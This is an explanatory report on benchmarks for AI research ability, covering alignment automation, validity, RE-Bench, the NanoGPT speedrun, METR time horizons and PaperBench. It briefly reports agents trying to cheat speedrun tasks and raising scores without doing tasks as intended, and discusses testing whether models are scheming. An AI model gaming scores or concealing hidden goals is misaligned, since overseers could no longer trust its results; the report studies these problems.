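# Measuring AI ability at empirical and conceptual research

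## Empirical research, conceptual research and what makes a measure valid

AI systems now do some of the work of scientific research, and researchers have built many tests of how well they do it. Most of these tests cover empirical research, whose results people can check by experiment or observation. Few cover conceptual research, which people have to judge by argument because checking it by experiment or formal proof is impractical. Many people expect AI to reach expert level at empirical research well before it does at conceptual research. The size of that gap matters a great deal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Alignment involves both kinds of research, and some plans for safe AI depend on AI doing much of the alignment research.

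One alignment task is to make a training method score higher on a set test. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a strong AI model can learn from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans who will have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have done by learning from correct answers. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct answers, a method that brings it to 75% scores 0.75. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit ideas to a server for scoring, with no limit on the number of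 submissions, according to the full account of the experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

Another alignment task is to judge whether an argument that a future AI would be safe is sound, which cannot be scored automatically. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the goal as estimating the probability that the next AI system is not "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers cannot release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and decide how far it applies to the new system. Suppose ten papers each offer evidence that the new system is not scheming. Someone who treats them as independent will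 conclude that the risk is low. But if all ten assume the same theory of how AI models behave, and the theory is wrong, the evidence in all of them is undermined at once. The conclusion was then overconfident, even if each paper was correct within its stated uncertainty.

### Three ways of evaluating research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" domains, people mainly check whether some precise quantity improved, such as how well a language model predicts internet text. Anthropic's experiment is in this category, as is much of the research that makes AI more capable.

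Carlsmith's category of normal science covers biology, physics and most experimental work on AI models. Evaluators ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. These questions take judgement, but scientists have a good record of agreeing on the answers. Carlsmith attributes this agreement to constant contact with experimental results and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. He therefore counts mathematics as normal science, though mathematicians can check a proof without an experiment. He also includes much alignment research, such as the finding that language models become notably misaligned after further training on insecure computer code.

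Evaluators of conceptual research have neither aid, and rely mainly on thinking about the work and arguing over it. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. In alignment, conceptual work includes proposing approaches that nobody can test yet, identifying ways AI could become dangerous, and writing safety cases, which are arguments that a particular system is safe to use.

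This definition depends on how the work can be evaluated, not on the skill needed to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could check it with mathematics and observation, so it does not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. Timing also matters. A forecast about the next decade has a factual answer, but nobody can know it when deciding whether to trust the forecast. Research can also change category. Proposals for AI systems to debate each other before a human judge were conceptual in 2018, but researchers have since become better able to test such ideas on real models.

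One commenter on the essay thought the three-way division a distraction and argued that what matters is how easy progress is to verify, which varies along a single spectrum. On this view, a few biologists with good judgement often work out the truth early from hints and indirect evidence, and more direct evidence then piles up until everyone else has to accept it. Philosophers, the commenter argued, have no such way to settle a dispute, so bad philosophical ideas survive. Carlsmith replied that he was happy to treat ease of verification as what ultimately matters, but that people also need to know what makes work easy or hard to verify. He named experimental feedback and formal methods as among the most important factors. The two positions are close, but knowing these factors is more useful for anyone building a test, because they show where a correct answer might come from.

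A second commenter argued that normal science itself depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had found two published figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters, one about 1 millisecond and the other about 10. Both measurements would hold up if repeated. One team had probably assumed, wrongly, that it was measuring reabsorption, and suspecting that takes conceptual thinking. Carlsmith agreed, but noted that once somebody proposes this explanation, scientists can plausibly test it. The commenter replied that this addresses only half the problem, because a reader can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing a particular idea, but not its claim that nothing is missing. That seems right, so even a field with plentiful experiments involves some judgements that are very hard to check.

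*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) points out that verification can be unsafe as well as difficult. The most direct test of whether a superintelligent AI is aligned would be to deploy it and see what happens, but a failure could be catastrophic.

### Why the order matters

Carlsmith expects that AI can take over empirical alignment research first, because where people can tell good results from bad, developers can use those judgments to train AI and correct its mistakes. He then expects automated empirical researchers to help automate conceptual research, mainly by running many experiments on methods of evaluation. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments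 and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones, as evidence of how it would do on problems too hard for anyone to check.

The order matters because AI may speed up the development of more capable AI. If alignment still depends on a small number of comparatively slow humans when that happens, they may run out of time. One response is to have each generation of AI help align the next. In the version that Bowkis and colleagues examine, developers first build agents (AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) that can do empirical alignment work. The agents then gather the evidence that their successors are safe, and humans hand over primary responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task. If conceptual ability arrives late, humans have to supply the conceptual judgement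 in the meantime, for a growing volume of research.

Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that this stage is manageable. He thinks that building an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers mostly requires more empirical work of the kind people already do, although he grants that the safety case for such an AI would be partly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried. They argue that even the tasks that look most mechanical require judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behavior, for example, has to choose which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what it finds. They mainly disagree with Carlsmith about whether success on checkable problems can show that an AI is good at uncheckable ones. They doubt it can, because nobody can directly confirm that an ability has carried over to a task whose results nobody can evaluate. *How do we more safely defer to AIs*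 (2026) argues that AI systems should be competent even at "hard to check, messy, and conceptually confusing work" before people defer to them.

### Three claims about the gap

Discussions of this gap often conflate three claims: that AI is worse at conceptual work, that its conceptual work is harder to evaluate, and that its ability at such work is harder to measure.

Carlsmith wrote in April 2025 that it was "not yet clear" whether conceptual research would be much harder to automate than empirical research, and he did not claim that AI was less capable at it. He already thought the best models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He also thought conceptual work might be easier to automate, because feedback on it does not have to wait for real-world experiments.

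He does claim that conceptual work is harder to evaluate, meaning that it is harder for a competent judge to tell whether a given piece of work is good. This applies to human work too, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy show. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to think that the problem is worse for AI work. For instance, when developers train a model to win human approval, the errors that remain tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss.

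Measurement concerns a system's performance over many pieces of work. It requires enough tasks, a scoring rule and some assurance that the scores are meaningful. It can be possible even where evaluation is not. For example, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved only after the agents' training data ended. A tester who knows the solution can score an agent's answer, even though a judge who did not know it might be unable to evaluate that answer. Conversely, an expert may find it easy to judge one research proposal, while a tester cannot afford to hire enough experts to judge several hundred.

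Difficulty in evaluation can cause a real weakness in ability, because developers find it easier to improve AI at work they can evaluate. It also makes scores expensive and noisy. But a lack of good scores is not evidence of low ability, and high scores on measurable tasks are weak evidence about the rest. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up alignment research as a whole, so they study ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that already have public benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Their agents reduced all ten failures, which is good evidence about problems that have benchmarks and much weaker evidence about problems that don't. The few tests of conceptual ability, such as the index in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper,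 Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), are recent.

### Reliability and validity

Nobody can measure an AI's research ability directly, the way one can measure a person's height, to use an example from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Testers instead give the AI tasks, score the results and infer the ability from the scores. Social scientists have long faced the same problem with traits such as personality, and AI researchers have borrowed their terms for the ways such inferences can go wrong.

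Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated. For example, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of at least 0.98 between scores from different runs of its benchmark. Only 79% of the individual tests gave the same verdict in all three runs, but averaging removed most of the noise. When people do the grading, reliability also depends on inter-rater agreement, which is how closely independent judges agree about the same work.

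Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks cover the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so it leaves out harder arithmetic. Similarly, a test in which models only criticize other people's arguments leaves out choosing a question and coming up with a new idea, which are also parts of conceptual research.

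Predictive validity is the degree to which scores predict performance on the real work, and Anthropic's experiment gives reason not to assume it. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model, using the company's production training systems. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one method and suspect that their own setup was at fault, so the result does not show that the original scores were worthless. Evidence on predictive validity is scarce. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of tests of common sense, describes the link between benchmark scores and practical usefulness as still largely unmapped.

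A test can be very reliable but have little validity, just as a clock that is always an hour fast is consistent but wrong. Reliability is also easier to demonstrate, because it only takes running the test again. Demonstrating validity requires some knowledge from outside the test of what the ability is and what good performance looks like, which is hard to get in conceptual research.

Existing benchmarks often have weaknesses even in easier fields. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the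 benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review does not cover benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, and its figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Of the benchmarks in the review, 81.3% relied at least partly on matching a model's answer exactly to a known one, and only 13.0% used any human ratings. Exact matching, the field's most common scoring method, suits questions with a single correct answer but cannot score an original argument, so tests of conceptual research need a different method.

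A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format produced more similar rankings than benchmarks for the same ability. One well-known test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. The study covered only tasks with a single exchange and automatic scoring, so it included no long research projects. Still, its results are a reason to be cautious when comparing empirical and conceptual scores. If models do better on an automatically scored coding test than on an essay test graded by experts,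 the difference in format could account for some of the gap.

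## Machine learning tasks scored automatically

Much of the evidence on AI's ability at empirical research comes from checkable tasks in machine learning, meaning tasks whose results can be scored quickly and reliably by a program or against a known answer. Such a test has four parts. The environment is a computer with some starting code, data and tools. The budget limits the time, computing power or money that an agent can use. A scoring function turns the agent's output into a number. A human baseline is needed to interpret that number, for example to tell whether making a program 10% faster would take a person an hour or a month.

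OpenAI's MLE-bench, from 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. Each competition already had a leaderboard, which OpenAI used as a human baseline to work out which medal an agent's entry would have won. The best agent it tested at the time earned at least a bronze medal in about 17% of the competitions. The comparison with humans is rough because Kaggle's competitors had different time limits and equipment from the agents.

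METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested people and AI agents under the same conditions in *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024). In total, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at its seven environments. Each participant, human or AI, received a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100s (powerful Nvidia chips for AI work) and a way to score their progress.

In one environment, participants optimize a kernel, a small program that does a calculation on such a chip. A participant starts with a working kernel, writes a new version and runs the scoring function, which times it. They can repeat this until the budget runs out. The final score is on a scale where 0 means no improvement on the starting kernel and 1 means matching a strong solution that METR prepared in advance. Two models from 2024, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote faster kernels than any of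 the nine human experts.

With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high at 32, where each side's score was the best of several attempts. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, and most of these scored close to 0. The agents did well by making many attempts and using the scoring function to find the few that were very good. This strategy is much harder to use in conceptual research, where somebody would have to read every attempt to find the good ones.

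By early 2026, several RE-Bench tasks were close to saturation, the point at which models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. METR now uses these tasks in a larger collection and counts each attempt as a success or a failure. In a check of its own methods, METR (2026) lists four tasks on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts. Its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 86% of attempts at one and in every attempt at the other three. The tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them, but Anthropic told METR that it had not.

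### The NanoGPT speedrun

A fixed reference solution becomes less useful once models can match it. One alternative is an open contest, in which there is always a better score to aim for. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, using eight H100 GPUs and a fixed collection of web text. The clock stops when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls to 3.28. Contestants can change the model's architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model as it learns) and almost everything else about the training. According to METR's analysis of the contest's history, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

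Some of this was original research. The third record introduced Muon, an optimizer that developers later used to train much larger models, such as Kimi K2. But METR attributes roughly 21x of the 31x total speedup to changes it rated shallow or moderate, such as switching to a newly released software library.

The official history credits AI agents with four records between late 2025 and early 2026, each alongside a human contributor. Specialist teams had built all four agents for this kind of work. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep. However, these contributions looked much like a random sample of recent human records, so they are not strong evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people. The history leaves out how closely people directed the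 agents, how many attempts failed and how much computing power the agents used.

To get better evidence, METR ran six models on the speedrun itself in a study from July 2026. The agents started from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent could edit one file, containing the code to build and train the model. A separate program, which the agent could not change, confirmed that the model was untrained, timed the run and calculated the loss. METR added these protections after agents tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task. Each agent tested ideas by training the model and used the results to decide what to try next. It had 32 chips for running experiments in parallel and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of the chips and of running the agent.

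The starting point matters because models may have learned later records from their training data, so a run can test memory as well as research ability. In an earlier METR run that started from the 12th record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". When METR questioned the models about records after the 78th, their answers showed no knowledge of them.

Noise can also inflate scores. Training a model twice with the same code gives slightly different losses and times, so an agent that tries many variants and keeps the best score will collect some lucky results. When METR reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times, the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 had a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 had one of about 1%, which is comparable to one or two human records.

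Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment, in which the AI company ran 18 models 153 times in total on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. To claim a record, an agent had to train its model from eight fixed random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. The average loss had to be far enough below 3.28 that the chance of passing by luck was roughly one in a thousand. This test is strict for a single claim, but an agent can make many claims. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in METR's study, and if an agent put that many useless variants through the test, it would have an almost even chance of setting at least one false record.

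Prime Intellect's agents had no internet access. They started from 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. These figures are for each model's best run, and Prime Intellect let promising runs continue for longer. Fable 5's run lasted 8.7 days and Opus 5's lasted 2.9. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap and Opus 5 had closed 36%, so the final scores partly reflect how long the runs lasted. However, the same two models also led when Prime Intellect compared all the models on equal budgets.

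According to Prime Intellect, most of the models found similar ideas and differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas when another change might have made them useful. In 42 runs, without any hint, the agent discovered that the loss varies slightly even when the code and the seed are the same. This variation is smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two methods on the same seed can reveal differences that an ordinary comparison would miss.

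An automatically scored task can indirectly test some kinds of judgement, such as interpreting noisy results, if good judgement leads to a better score. It is less clear how well the speedrun tests originality. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, but most human records do not contain one either.

### Comparing agents and people by cost

A 1.5% speedup is hard to interpret without knowing what it would cost for people to achieve it. METR therefore proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would make equal progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

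To estimate what human improvements cost, METR interviewed two of the speedrun's most prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind many more records from their code and discussion. The model's estimates for the six records were too low by 37% in total, and correcting for this gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

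Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300. That much human work would produce an improvement of about 1.3%, and the agent achieved the same improvement for the same amount. It made little progress after that. Its final solution was only about 1.5% faster, whereas $10,000 of human work would produce a 4% improvement. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300, and those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were zero.

METR explains this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, but running it again does not help much because the rest are too high. People are slower but can reach more of the tree. RE-Bench showed a similar pattern in 2024, when agents led on small budgets and people on large ones. If agents become better value at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross, so there will be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened across all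 of frontier AI development, many definitions would count it as automated AI research.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 would fall to $120 if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. METR thinks its estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the time contributors spent thinking about ideas in general and the earlier research that inspired some records. The agents also probably spent more than necessary, because experiments made up 70–90% of the spending in most runs and METR did little to make them efficient. But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons dramatically, because the agents had mostly stopped improving.

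Some of the improvements were also worth less than the score suggested. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the two best agents' changes. The maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change continued training past the planned end and stopped as soon as the loss reached the target, which made training faster under the rules but was closely fitted to that target. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. An expert reviewer can distinguish a general improvement from a narrow trick, but the scoring function gives both the same credit if they save the same amount of time.

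### Time horizons

An expenditure horizon covers one problem. METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, combines results from many tasks into one number. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method as it stood before November 2026. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of one times four. When a task has too few successful attempts, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. It did this for 29% of the 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation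 and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2, so *h* is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, which means that each doubling of length reduces the odds of success by the same factor. For example, suppose a model has *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1. Each doubling then halves the odds:

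| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 50% time horizon is two hours, and its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. Both numbers come from the same curve, so they are not independent. METR (2026) points out that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can have a lower 80% horizon as a result, because the whole curve becomes flatter.

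The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to a project, and someone who already knew it well would often be faster.

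METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, and the slope of the trend gives the doubling time. On the original tasks, horizons had doubled about every four months. By early 2026, there were too few long tasks to test the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

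The trend is better established than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Including failed human attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

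The doubling time is more robust because many errors affect every model in the same way. Suppose three models, released four months apart, have measured horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, the true horizons are 30 minutes, 1 hour and 2 hours, which still double every four months. But an error that grows with the length of the task would change the trend. METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and progress look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

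METR found that a model's horizon can also depend on a few tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, but it fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR excluded public tasks, mostly because this removed the model's high scores on RE-Bench. When METR instead counted every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved the model's results. Its occasional failures on those easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so the curve crossed 50% at a longer task length. METR thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, and its published margins of error often extend to half or double the estimate.

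A constant doubling time also does not show that ability is growing at a constant rate. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared this with how long the task took humans. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They add that there is no reason to assume that tasks longer than the current ones will follow the same pattern. Forecasters have a similar problem, since *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes four curves that fit the earlier data equally well but give very different forecasts.

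Human time also predicts difficulty less well in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time people needed had little correlation with whether AI succeeded. Human time may therefore not predict how hard a piece of conceptual research is for AI. Testing this would require a way to decide which attempts had succeeded.

### What people do before and after the scoring

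In all of these tests, people choose the question. Neither the contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun nor the agents have to decide whether making a small language model train faster is worthwhile. The answer is not obvious, since Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that methods from this kind of contest would scale up or that developers would use them in real training. A researcher free to choose projects would have to consider this before starting.

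People also choose the metric, which can be the hardest part. Before Anthropic's nine copies of Claude could start work, researchers had to turn the problem of supervising AI systems smarter than people into a number. They did this by using a weak model in place of the human supervisors. But the number is only relevant to the original problem if the weak model's mistakes resemble those people would make when supervising a much smarter system. Whether they do is a conceptual question that a higher score does not help answer. Some evidence suggests that current models are weak at this part of the work. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

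The need for a metric also affects which problems testers choose. METR looks for problems with well-defined goals, regular progress and results that are easy to verify, and it acknowledges that simplifying AI research in this way could overstate how useful agents are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) similarly argues that AI benchmarks in general tend to leave out the messiness of real work, because they need results that a program can mark as right or wrong. METR reports some direct evidence of this in its account of its method. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

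Researchers also have to recognize when a result is meaningless, and in these tests people do much of this work for the agents. METR's staff reran the speedrun results to see which improvements were real, and the contest's maintainer identified the ones that were too narrow to be useful. For the time horizon, METR has several people check whether the agent in a suspicious run raised its score without doing the task as intended, and correct the score where necessary. Agents can do some of this checking themselves. Prime Intellect's best agents measured the noise in their experiments, and Station noticed that a setting in the speedrun code was having no effect. Another run or a look at the code could expose these problems, but rerunning an experiment can't show that its metric is a poor substitute for the real goal.

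## Tests of replicating published papers

The tests above work because their goal is a single number, such as training time, but few research projects have a goal like that. Testers can cover a wider range of research by asking agents to replicate published papers. The results are then already known, and experts can say in advance what a successful attempt would include. Replication also resembles research because it involves understanding a method, writing code, running experiments and finding out why they fail.

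Three benchmarks of this kind differ mainly in what they give the agent. In CORE-Bench, which researchers at Princeton released in 2024, the agent gets a paper's code and data and has to rerun the analysis. In the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, from Meta and the University of Edinburgh, the agent gets a working program and usually a description of how somebody improved it. In OpenAI's PaperBench, the agent gets only the paper and has to write all the code.

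### PaperBench

For *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) chose 20 papers from the 2024 meeting of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They used a language model to filter out unsuitable papers, such as those that needed several computers or new data from human participants. They also excluded position papers and pure theory, so the benchmark deliberately leaves out conceptual research. They then contacted the researchers behind 42 papers, and those behind 20 agreed to help.

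The agent receives the paper and a list of clarifications from its authors. It must write the code from scratch, along with a script that runs all the experiments. It can search the web but must not use the authors' own code. The testers then run the script on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent copied into a file.

Each paper has its own rubric, a list of criteria for grading the agent's work. Two engineers drafted it and revised it with one of the paper's authors, which took weeks per paper. They divided the paper's main contributions into smaller and smaller parts until an expert could check each part in less than 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria across the 20 papers. Some concern whether the code is correct, some whether the script ran a certain experiment, and some whether the outcome matches the paper. The agent never sees the rubric, so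 it has to work out which results matter.

A rubric has the structure of a tree. Every item has a weight for its importance relative to the others in its group, and a group's score is the weighted average of the items in it. Suppose an invented paper finds that a new training method makes an image classifier more accurate than the standard method does. An agent's attempt might score as follows:

| Part of the rubric | Weight of the part | Criteria, with their weights within the part | Score |
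|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2 | New method is correct (1): pass. Standard method is correct (1): pass | 100% |
| Experiments | 1 | Script trains both methods on the full dataset (1): pass | 100% |
| Results | 1 | New method is more accurate (4): fail. Standard method's accuracy matches the paper (1): pass | 20% |

The total is (2 × 100% + 1 × 100% + 1 × 20%) / 4 = 80%. The agent gets a high score even though it failed to reproduce the paper's main finding. The score also depends on the weights. If the code had a weight of 1 and the results a weight of 2, the same work would score 60%. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid.

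PaperBench gives credit for code and experiments because agents so rarely matched a paper's results that scores would otherwise have stayed near zero. Of its 8,316 criteria, 566 (7%) are about results, though their share of the total score depends on how the criteria are weighted.

The best agent in the main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%, while OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Most models often stopped early, either treating the task as finished or having met a problem they could not solve. The testers then changed the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, so that agents had to keep working. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%. With the new scaffold, o1 scored 43% on the criteria about code, 4.5% on those about running experiments and zero on those about results, so its total was mostly credit for code that looked right.

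For comparison, eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one attempted four of the papers. Three people tried each paper, and after a week only the best of the three continued. On the three papers with complete data, people scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%. The model was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. RE-Bench showed the same pattern. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the human score is the best of three attempts while the model's is an average, and the people could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

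The people scored 72% on code but only 9% on results, so low scores on results are not unique to AI. Even skilled people rarely matched a paper's findings in 48 hours. The original authors' code would not get full marks either, because it is often incomplete or has bugs.

### Grading by AI

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand, so PaperBench uses an AI grader based on OpenAI's o3-mini. For each criterion, the grader reads the paper, the nearby parts of the rubric and the most relevant files in the agent's work, then writes out its reasoning and gives a pass or a fail. Grading one attempt this way costs about $66, compared with roughly $1,200 for a human expert.

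To check the grader, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the results. The grader agreed with the human grades 83% of the time, while random guessing agreed 48% of the time. A grader based on o1 did about as well but cost $830 per paper. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.45, the o3-mini grader scored 0.94 on criteria about results and 0.72 on those about code, probably because it can compare a result with the one in the paper but has to judge whether code is correct by reading it. The agents earned most of their credit for code, where the grader is least reliable.

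Random grading errors matter little because they tend to cancel out over hundreds of criteria, but a grader that consistently passes code that merely looks plausible would favor the agents best at writing such code. Starace and colleagues had not tested the grader on work designed to fool it, but they suggest doing so.

The benchmark also has a cheaper version that grades only the code, without running it. o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so plausible code is weak evidence that the whole replication works.

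Grading conceptual research would be harder for an AI. PaperBench's grader has the original paper and criteria that one of the paper's authors has approved, so it only has to decide whether the agent's work meets those criteria. Its 83% agreement with people is weak evidence of how well an AI could judge an original argument.

### CORE-Bench

In the hardest version of CORE-Bench, the agent gets a paper's code and data but no instructions for running them. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as which group of patients had the highest median on some measure. The original 45 tasks come from papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences.

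Scores on CORE-Bench rose quickly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5. In December 2025, the benchmark's developers announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%. They had given the same model 42% a week earlier. Its score rose to 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini replaced their scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and to 95% when the developers corrected grading errors that he had helped find.

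The errors affected nine tasks. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on how much the three results varied. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference could make an answer fail. Some questions had more than one reasonable interpretation, and one task had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online. Nobody had noticed most of these problems when the best agents scored about 20%, because agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

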